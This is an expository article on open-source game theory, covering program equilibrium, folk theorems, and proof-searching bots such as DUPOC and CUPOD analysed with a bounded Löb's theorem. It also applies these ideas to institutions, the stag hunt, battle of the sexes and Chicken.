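# Open-source game theory for bargaining, coordination and many-player games

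## What is a game between programs that read each other?

Open-source game theory is the study of players who act through computer programs, where each program can read the others' code before it chooses an action. Game theory analyses situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, and it usually assumes that no participant can see how the others decide. When programs can read each other's code, self-interested players can sustain results that they otherwise could not. The best-known example is cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which standard theory predicts that both players will refuse to cooperate.

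Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the idea of games between programs that read each other to Howard and McAfee, who in the 1980s each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The central definition comes from *Program Equilibrium*, by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004). It starts from John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that another program can read. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) coined the label "open-source game theory" in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, alluding to software whose code anyone may inspect.

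### The base game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which assign each player a number for every combination of actions. A higher number is better for that player. The ordinary game in which the programs choose actions is called the *base game*, to distinguish it from the game in which the players choose programs.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open, and worst in the reverse case. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which opening the space counts as cooperating and keeping it closed as defecting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses what it calls the traditional payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator,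 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

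Mutual defection is also a poor result, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. An outcome is *efficient* if no change can make one player better off without making another worse off, so mutual defection is inefficient. The other three outcomes in the table are efficient, including the two in which one player exploits the other, because any move away from 5, 0 leaves the exploiter worse off. An efficient outcome can therefore be very unequal.

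One more quantity matters for everything that follows. A player's *minimax payoff* is the payoff the other players can hold that player down to, however well the player responds. To find it, take each thing the others might do, work out the player's best reply, and pick the case in which even the best reply earns least. In symbols, player i's minimax payoff is

v_i = min over s₋ᵢ of max over a_i of u_i(s₋ᵢ, a_i),

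where a_i is an action of player i, u_i is that player's payoff and s₋ᵢ is what the others do, including any randomising between actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent cooperates with probability q, the best reply is always to defect, which earns 1 + 4q on average. The opponent makes this as small as possible by setting q to zero, so the minimax payoff is 1.

### The program game

In the *program game*, n players simultaneously submit one program each. Each program receives the code of the other n − 1 programs as input and outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each action. The base game then determines the payoffs. A program may ignore its input, so any player can still submit "always defect". A *conditional program* is one whose action depends on the code of the other programs.

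A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one alone. If U_i(p₁, …, pₙ) stands for player i's expected payoff when the players submit p₁ to pₙ, the condition is that no player i has an alternative program p′_i with

U_i(p₁, …, p′_i, …, pₙ) > U_i(p₁, …, p_i, …, pₙ).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. A player who switches programs may change the other players' actions, because their programs read the new code, whereas a player who switches actions in the base game leaves the others' actions unchanged.

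The definition works only if every combination of programs yields an outcome, and some do not. Two programs that each run the other and wait for its answer will never finish. Tennenholtz avoids this with a programming language that has no loops, so every program stops, and gives a very low payoff to any player who submits an invalid program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the players to a set of programs that all halt when run against one another.

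It also matters that programs respond to each other's code and not directly to each other's actions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each commit to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, so the commitments don't determine which one occurs. A rule that assigns one action to every possible text of the other player's program avoids both problems.

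### Why comparing code makes cooperation an equilibrium

The simplest conditional program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code equals its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for a program's own text. In languages without such a term, a technique called quining lets a program reconstruct its own code.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If player 1 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program defects and player 1 earns at most 1. Player 1 could earn 5 only by defecting while player 2's program cooperates, but player 2's program cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. The same holds for player 2, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

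The payoffs among this program and the two simplest unconditional ones are as follows.

| Player 1's program | Against text-comparing | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-comparing | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Readable code makes cooperation possible, but two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against unconditional defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise can be reproduced in the program game if each player submits a program that plays the equilibrium action regardless of the other programs.

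### The folk theorem

The same construction also works in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game with finitely many players and actions, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing or randomising between their actions independently, and it gives every player at least the minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one for repeated games that was common knowledge among them. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation in later rounds deters players from deviating, whereas programs that read each other can retaliate within a single round.

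With n players, everyone submits the same program. It contains each player's part in the target outcome and, for every player, a list of what the others must do to hold that player to the minimax payoff. When the program runs for a given player, it first compares player 1's code with its own. If they differ, it plays the given player's part in punishing player 1 and stops. Otherwise it checks player 2, and so on. If all the programs match, it plays the given player's part in the target outcome. A player who deviates alone earns at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the target outcome.

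The theorem applies to unequal outcomes as well as equal ones. Suppose the target in the prisoner's dilemma is that player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates half the time. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4 and player 2's is 1.5. Both payoffs exceed 1, so this too is a program equilibrium. Player 2 would prefer the equal split but cannot get it by changing only its own program.

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, which limits what they can achieve. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. If a shared coin toss decided who fights, each player's expected payoff would be 5. Without a shared coin, the best equal expected payoff is only 3⅛ each, which they get by each fighting with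 probability 5/8. It is lower because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish.

The programs lack *shared randomness*, meaning random numbers that they can all read and use to correlate their choices. Kalai and colleagues show that two players can generate it themselves. In a simple version, each player submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, along with their commitment. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes; if they differ, the roles reverse. Either player can make the two outcomes equally likely by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the other picks. If a player refuses this arrangement, the opponent fights, and the player who refused gets a payoff of at most 2.

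With lotteries of this sort, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers every payoff pair that joint randomisation can produce, provided that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Players can still choose not to commit to anything. The result extends to n players if those punishing a deviator can correlate their punishments. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) prove a folk theorem for contracts that refer to one another, as long as the players have no private information.

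### Text, simulation and proof

Exact comparison is easy to analyse but brittle. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, if two people write slightly different versions of the text-comparing program, the programs will defect against each other, even though both people meant to cooperate. A program can instead simulate its opponent by running the opponent's code, but two programs that simulate each other without a stopping rule never finish. A program can also search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. This tolerates differences in wording, but it may take impractically long, and may be hopeless when the opponent is as opaque as a large neural network.

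### What counts as a program

The theory applies to any fixed, readable rule for choosing an action, whether or not a computer runs it, as long as the other side can make its own behaviour depend on that rule. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A flexible lawyer is accommodating towards another flexible lawyer and aggressive towards anyone else, so hiring one is much like submitting the text-comparing program.

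Software is the most literal case. Tennenholtz had in mind agents that trade online for their owners. Cooper and colleagues add smart contracts, which are agreements written as code that runs automatically, and language models acting on human-written prompts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs and revise them after reading the opponent's code from the previous round.

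Institutions fit the model less closely. Critch and colleagues point out that one company can read another's bylaws, and Duclaux and colleagues add government constitutions. Peters and Szentes (2009), in the working version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, give a precise example from tax law. Pennsylvania exempts commuters from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. If the neighbouring state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania could drop its own exemption at no cost. The neighbour therefore needs a conditional law too, and each law has to refer to the other.

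Some bills take effect only if enough other legislatures pass them. Under the National Popular Vote Compact, American states agree to award their presidential electors to the winner of the nationwide vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. Virginia joined in April 2026, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*. According to National Popular Vote's campaign page *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, 18 states and the District of Columbia, which together hold 222 votes, have enacted the compact. Until states with the other 48 votes join, each member chooses its electors as before, so a state that joins early does not risk giving up its electors alone.

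### What the prisoner's dilemma leaves out

Program equilibrium looks easier than it is in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for. Many games have several good outcomes, and the folk theorem makes each of them an equilibrium but doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same contract, and they probably won't unless they talk first. *Program equilibrium* by itself assumes that the players coordinate on the same equilibrium.

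Talking helps less when the players disagree about which contract is best. A *bargaining problem* is a game with several efficient outcomes over which the players' preferences conflict. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two people each choose whether to insist on having an indivisible item or to yield it. If exactly one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get 0. Suppose each player submits a program of Tennenholtz's type with their own favourite outcome as the target. The texts differ, so each program punishes the other player by insisting with probability 3/5, and each player's expected payoff is 1.2. Either player would have done better by accepting the other's proposal, which gives them 2. *Miscoordination* is an inefficient result like this one, in which each player acts for a different efficient outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility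 Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games concentrated on their equilibria and not on players' failure to coordinate on one.

Games with more than two players raise further problems. Program equilibrium protects only against a player who deviates alone. Tennenholtz's n-player program punishes only the first mismatch it finds, so if players 2 and 3 both deviate, the others punish only player 2. It may also be hard to punish only the player who deviated. If a hundred people pay for something they all share, and the only way to punish one of them is for everyone else to stop paying, a single misprint in one program is enough to end the arrangement.

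## Why do some cooperative-looking institutions defect once they can be read?

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it can be hard to predict what two programs will do when they can read each other's rules. Critch and colleagues model institutions as programs of this kind, each trying to prove how the other will act. In their model, some rules that look generous lead to mutual defection, and some that look suspicious lead to mutual cooperation. The explanation is a theorem of logic about statements that would be true if they were provable.

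### Two programs that search for proofs

A *proof system* is a formal language with axioms and rules of inference, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. Critch and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or an extension of it. Numbers can encode programs, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement of arithmetic, whatever programming language the program is written in. They assume the system is *sound*, meaning everything it proves is true.

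Each program has a budget, k. It goes through every string of at most k characters and checks whether the string is a proof of a particular statement about its opponent. *DUPOC* stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DUPOC(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search for a proof, of at most k characters, that
        the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search succeeds: cooperate
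    otherwise: defect
```

*CUPOD*, "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the actions the other way round:

```
CUPOD(k), on reading the opponent's code:
    search for a proof, of at most k characters, that
        the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if the search succeeds: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. It cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, so it never exploits a cooperator. DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, so it is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates against an opponent that defects.

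The budget affects what the programs do. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates, because no proof of the opponent's defection fits into ten characters. With a budget of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds a proof and defects.

If the budget k is large enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC would do against a copy of itself with a very large budget. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

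### Why the infinite regress argument fails

The usual argument that DUPOC defects against its copy is that it must first prove that the copy cooperates. The copy cooperates only if it proves that the original cooperates, which requires a proof about the copy, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so no proof would fit within the budget and both programs would defect.

The proof needs only one fact about the two copies, which is clear from their code. If there is a proof of at most k characters that they cooperate, then they cooperate. The proof therefore doesn't have to retrace the opponent's search. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to facts of this kind. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. In the informal version given in *Open technical problem*, logical reasoners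 who believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true will believe the prophecy.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Barasz and colleagues used it to show that two copies of FairBot, which is DUPOC with an unlimited budget, cooperate. Critch (2016) proved a version for limited budgets. Write □ₘ(p) for the statement "p has a proof of at most m characters", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some number k₁,

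□_f(k) (p[k]) → p[k],

where f is an increasing computable function that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system can prove p[k] for every k above k₂.

For two copies of DUPOC, p[k] is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and f(k) is k. The condition holds because each copy searches for a proof of p[k] and cooperates if it finds one.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself, much as a program can contain a description of its own code. Ψ is the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then both copies cooperate." Ignoring proof lengths, the argument has five steps.

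1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof step by step yields a second proof, which shows that Ψ has a proof.
2. Ψ states that if it has a proof, both copies cooperate. Putting this together with the second proof gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. Each copy finds such a proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ has a proof, both copies cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so those steps are themselves a proof of Ψ.
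5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by steps 1 to 3 both copies cooperate.

With a limited budget, the proof that the copies find in step 3 must have at most k characters. The argument only mentions the number k, without writing out a search through k-character strings, and k takes few characters to write. A trillion, for example, has 13 digits. The length of the argument therefore grows much more slowly than k, and for large enough k it fits within the limit.

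DUPOC always stops and uses no randomness, so it has exactly one outcome against its copy, which depends on whether a short enough proof exists. Some people argue instead that nothing determines the outcome, because cooperation and defection are both consistent. The five steps lead to cooperation because a proof of cooperation makes DUPOC cooperate, while a proof of defection has no effect on it. CUPOD responds only to a proof of defection, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the five steps shows that two copies of CUPOD defect.

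*Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem* changes the program slightly so that the self-referring sentence is unnecessary. Suppose each copy cooperates if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Any proof that the copies cooperate would, with one more line, prove this statement and so make them cooperate. This reasoning itself proves the statement, so the copies find the proof and cooperate. A proposed version for limited budgets tries longer and longer proofs, on the assumption that proving its own cooperation would take only a fixed number of extra steps.

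### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions could use the same reasoning. Suppose each has adopted policies, and a culture, under which it will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel, and write up what they find. Both institutions then sign a document, which Critch and colleagues call a *cooperative affidavit*, with the inspection records attached. It argues as follows:

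1. This document and the attached records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read them, and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies lead it to cooperate once it reaches that conclusion.
4. Therefore both institutions will cooperate.

The argument is circular, but so is the reasoning that makes two copies of DUPOC cooperate. The affidavit isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. Most of the effort goes into adopting the policies and producing records that both sides trust. The affidavit refers directly to itself, while the standard proof above goes through the separate sentence Ψ. Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem also has a proof that refers directly to itself, and *Open technical problem* took up the search for one.

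Institutions that resemble CUPOD may instead start to defect when they can read each other. Suppose two companies share safety data, and each has a policy of stopping if it can establish that the other will stop. While neither knows much about how the other makes decisions, neither can establish this, so both keep sharing. If they then show each other how they make decisions, a prediction that both will stop can be self-fulfilling in the same way as the affidavit. Each company's policy looked cooperative, but the sharing depended on neither being able to predict the other.

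Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings, deliberately or not, to consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies first. They also argue that DUPOC-like policies give others a reason to be readable. DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify within its budget that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse.

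### What if only one institution changes its policy?

The advice is based on what happens when two institutions of the same kind meet. If only one has changed its policy, DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would then defect while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it in November 2026 and verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

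Their proof relies on the symmetry between the two actions. They built a proof system with one symbol for cooperating and one for defecting. Under one axiom, one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axiom doesn't fix which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So a statement has a proof of at most k characters exactly when the swapped statement has one.

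Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD's code. When the two programs play each other, DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD. Each statement is the swapped form of the other, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This result holds for every k, unlike the results for two copies of the same program.

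Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument of this kind, but an ordinary proof checker does not treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues designed their system to treat them alike, even in how its sentences name programs. Their theorem is about that system and doesn't automatically carry over to others.

With the payoffs from the first section, the choice between the two programs looks like this:

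| Player 1's program | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CUPOD | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does better with DUPOC in both columns. This is a stronger reason for the 2022 advice than the original, because a CUPOD-like institution loses by keeping its policy, whatever its partner does. It also means that an institution that switches to DUPOC before its partner will exploit that partner. Once both have switched, neither can gain by changing to any other program, because a player could earn more than 3 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, which never happens.

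### Programs that test conditionals

DUPOC requires proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program that Critch and colleagues call *CIMCIC*, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", requires only proof that the opponent will cooperate *if* CIMCIC does. It defects if it finds no such proof.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each will cooperate only if the other does. Each copy searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. A proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof of that conditional, so it would make both copies cooperate. DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate with each other for the same reason. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving the conditional, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent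 does too.

*DIMCID* is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In an easy exercise, Critch and colleagues ask what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and they answer that both cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that this answer is wrong for large k, and that DIMCID then defects against every program. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" means the same as "I defect or my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by one step into a proof of that statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects, and the argument uses no information about the opponent.

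CIMCIC avoids this trap. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove its conditional, but that would make it cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. The true mirror image of CIMCIC is *DIMDID*, which defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects". DIMDID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, whereas DIMCID, whose rule differs by one word, behaves just like a program that always defects.

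The correction also settles the outcome of DUPOC against DIMCID, which was an open problem in 2022. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, and so it defects too.

### Why a failed search is hard to prove

When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects, but CUPOD can't prove it. DUPOC defects because it finds no proof of at most k characters that CUPOD cooperates. To prove that DUPOC defects, CUPOD would have to show that no such proof exists, and showing this may itself need more than k characters.

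Duclaux and colleagues give an example of a program that must defect against its own copy. The program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against that copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters.

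To show that a search for a proof found nothing, one must show that no proof of about the same length ends in a contradiction, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. For any given n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than zero. Nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem*.

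The outcomes of several matchups depend on this problem, including CUPOD against CIMCIC, another open problem from 2022. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within its budget, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither proof fits within the budget, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the possibilities to these three outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues proved which proofs determine the outcome, and that finding either proof within the budget would answer the bounded consistency problem.

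The problem also affects *PrudentBot*, a program that Barasz and colleagues described for unlimited budgets. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, whereas DUPOC cooperates with them even though it could safely exploit them. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget exists. Such programs might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

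Duclaux and colleagues answered yes by giving both searches a budget of k, but they could not determine whether this bounded PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy. To cooperate, it must prove that the copy defects against an unconditional defector, which the copy does because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Barasz and colleagues' version carries out this check in a stronger proof system, but when the budget is limited, the only remedy is to increase it. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the budget, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other, and each also defects against DUPOC.

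This table gives the outcomes for large k when both programs have the same budget. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the row program's action comes first. "Open" marks outcomes that depend on the bounded consistency problem.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open | D, D |
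| CIMCIC | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C | D, D |
| DIMCID | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Bounded PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | open | open | open | D, D |

### How far do the results reach?

Two DUPOCs can cooperate under more than one proof system. Critch and colleagues require a system that can describe any computable function, write the number k in roughly log k characters, and use abbreviations. They also assume that a proof that checks another proof is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, where the checking proof's length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the original's length. This is enough because the argument only checks proofs far shorter than k. AI models wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code, but Lean checks AI-written and human-written proofs in the same way.

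The two programs need not be identical either. Critch showed that DUPOC-like programs cooperate with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. This is a large advantage over the text-comparing program, which won't cooperate if its opponent's text contains a misprint. But these results concern games with two actions, and Critch and colleagues left a three-action version as an open problem.

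The size of k is a more serious gap. The theorem guarantees that some threshold for cooperation exists, but nobody has calculated it for a realistic system, so we don't know how much computation cooperation would take in practice. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

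Searching is also slow. The number of strings to check grows exponentially with their length, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running the searches. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs first try the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the programs follow a common standard, because a proof written for one version of the code may not fit another.

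The theorem also holds with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. When q is 0.9, these are 80% and 81%.

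This kind of randomness differs from uncertainty about the opponent, because both copies still read each other's full code and prove an exact statement about it. Levine notes that a program facing unfamiliar code may have to act before it has found a proof, and would then need degrees of confidence. One approach is *logical induction*, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Duclaux and colleagues also model programs with partial information about each other, and test them in experiments.

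### Do human institutions reason this way?

The theorem applies to reasoners that can draw conclusions from their beliefs and reason about arguments, including how long an argument is. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, since adding them makes any reasoner more powerful. People and organisations have them to some degree, and the argument doesn't need mathematical notation. *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* gives the example of a host who sends the message "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited." Here "implicitly" means that the invitation follows from things the guest knows. The guest can follow the same steps as the proof above and conclude that they are invited.

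The post also warns that this is not a theorem about real people, who may accept every premise of an argument and still doubt its conclusion. The same is true of the affidavit. Two copies of DUPOC will find the proof if it fits within their budgets, but the managers of two companies may not follow a circular argument to its end, or trust each other to do so.

Critch and colleagues cite research on self-fulfilling prophecies as evidence that something similar happens in practice. Economists have argued, for example, that a currency can collapse because investors expect it to. This evidence is indirect, because economic models of such crises usually involve repeated interaction or don't specify how the participants know each other's strategies, whereas DUPOC and CUPOD read each other's rules and act once. The examples are also disputed. Paul Krugman argued in 1996 that the currency crises of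 the 1990s supported the idea less strongly than some researchers had claimed.

Critch and colleagues give another reason to take the model seriously. A Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game already requires players to predict each other correctly, which usually takes some communication. If they can explain themselves well enough for that, they may also be able to reveal commitments like DUPOC's, and so reach a better result than mutual defection.

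However, predicting what someone will do today is easier than verifying that a rule will bind them in the future. Levine points out that people only partly know each other's intentions, and rely on contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. In the model, a program reads the same code that its opponent runs. But a company can change its policy after an inspection, or its staff can ignore it, and the affidavit includes no penalty for either.

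## Can readable programs coordinate when they prefer different outcomes?

The programs in the previous section all play the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target. Three other standard games show how much readable code helps when the target is less obvious. DUPOC and CUPOD each behave the same way in every game with two actions because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, such programs don't refer to payoffs, so only the value of each outcome changes between games.

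### Stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or hares, which each can catch alone. The payoffs below and the later ones for Chicken come from *Parametric Open Source Games* by Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026).

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

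Both players like the stag outcome best, and it is a Nash equilibrium even in ordinary play. But both hunting hare is also a Nash equilibrium. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 3q on average and hunting hare earns 1 + q, so stag is better only when q is above one half. Two players who doubt each other can therefore get stuck hunting hare.

Readable code can remove each player's doubt about whether the other will hunt stag. Suppose DUPOC treats hunting stag as cooperating, so it hunts stag if it proves that the other program will, and hunts hare otherwise. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, two copies with a large enough budget both hunt stag. Against a program that always hunts hare, DUPOC also hunts hare and earns 1, the most any program can earn against it. So if both players start with "always hunt hare", either can switch to DUPOC without lowering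 its payoff, and the other then gains by switching too. Without readable code, the first player to switch to stag would drop from 1 to 0.

### Battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers a football match.

| | Player 2 goes to the opera | Player 2 goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
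| Player 1 goes to the football | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs are the same as in the first section's game about an indivisible item, and going to one's own favourite place corresponds to insisting. In a third Nash equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5 and gets 1.2 on average.

With readable code, each player can make their choice depend on the other's program, but they still need to aim for the same outcome. Suppose player 1's program goes to the opera if it proves that player 2 will, and otherwise goes to the football. Player 2's program goes to the football if it proves that player 1 will, and otherwise goes to the opera. If going to the opera counts as cooperating, player 1 has submitted DUPOC and player 2 has submitted CUPOD. DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, so player 1 goes to the football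 and player 2 goes to the opera. Each is alone at the event the other prefers, and both get 0.

This is an instance of a theorem that Duclaux and colleagues proved. If one program is the mirror image of another, with the two actions swapped throughout its code, the programs always play opposite actions against each other. Players with opposite preferences may well write mirror-image programs, and opposite actions are the worst result in this game.

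The Scheduling Game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* raises the same difficulty. The paper also discusses whether talking before play would help, citing a 1991 result by the economist Matthew Rabin. He found that talking guarantees players in a bargaining problem a minimum payoff if they know each other's strategies exactly, but not under a weaker assumption about what they know.

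### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players swerving is not a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because either could gain by going straight. Without randomising, the only Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player swerves. In a third equilibrium, each player swerves with probability 1/3, so they crash 4/9 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 1.67.

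Readable code makes mutual swerving an equilibrium. If DUPOC treats swerving as cooperating, two copies of it swerve and earn 3 each. Neither player can then gain by switching programs, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma.

DUPOC loses more by carrying out its threat in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to defect, but in Chicken the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. Against a program that always goes straight, DUPOC also goes straight and earns 0, while a program that swerved would earn 1.

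An alternative is a program that swerves if it proves that the other will go straight, and otherwise goes straight. Given a large enough budget, it makes the best reply to any program that always takes the same action, but two copies of it crash. This is the program from the previous section that must defect against its own copy, with the actions renamed.

### Why identical programs choose the same action

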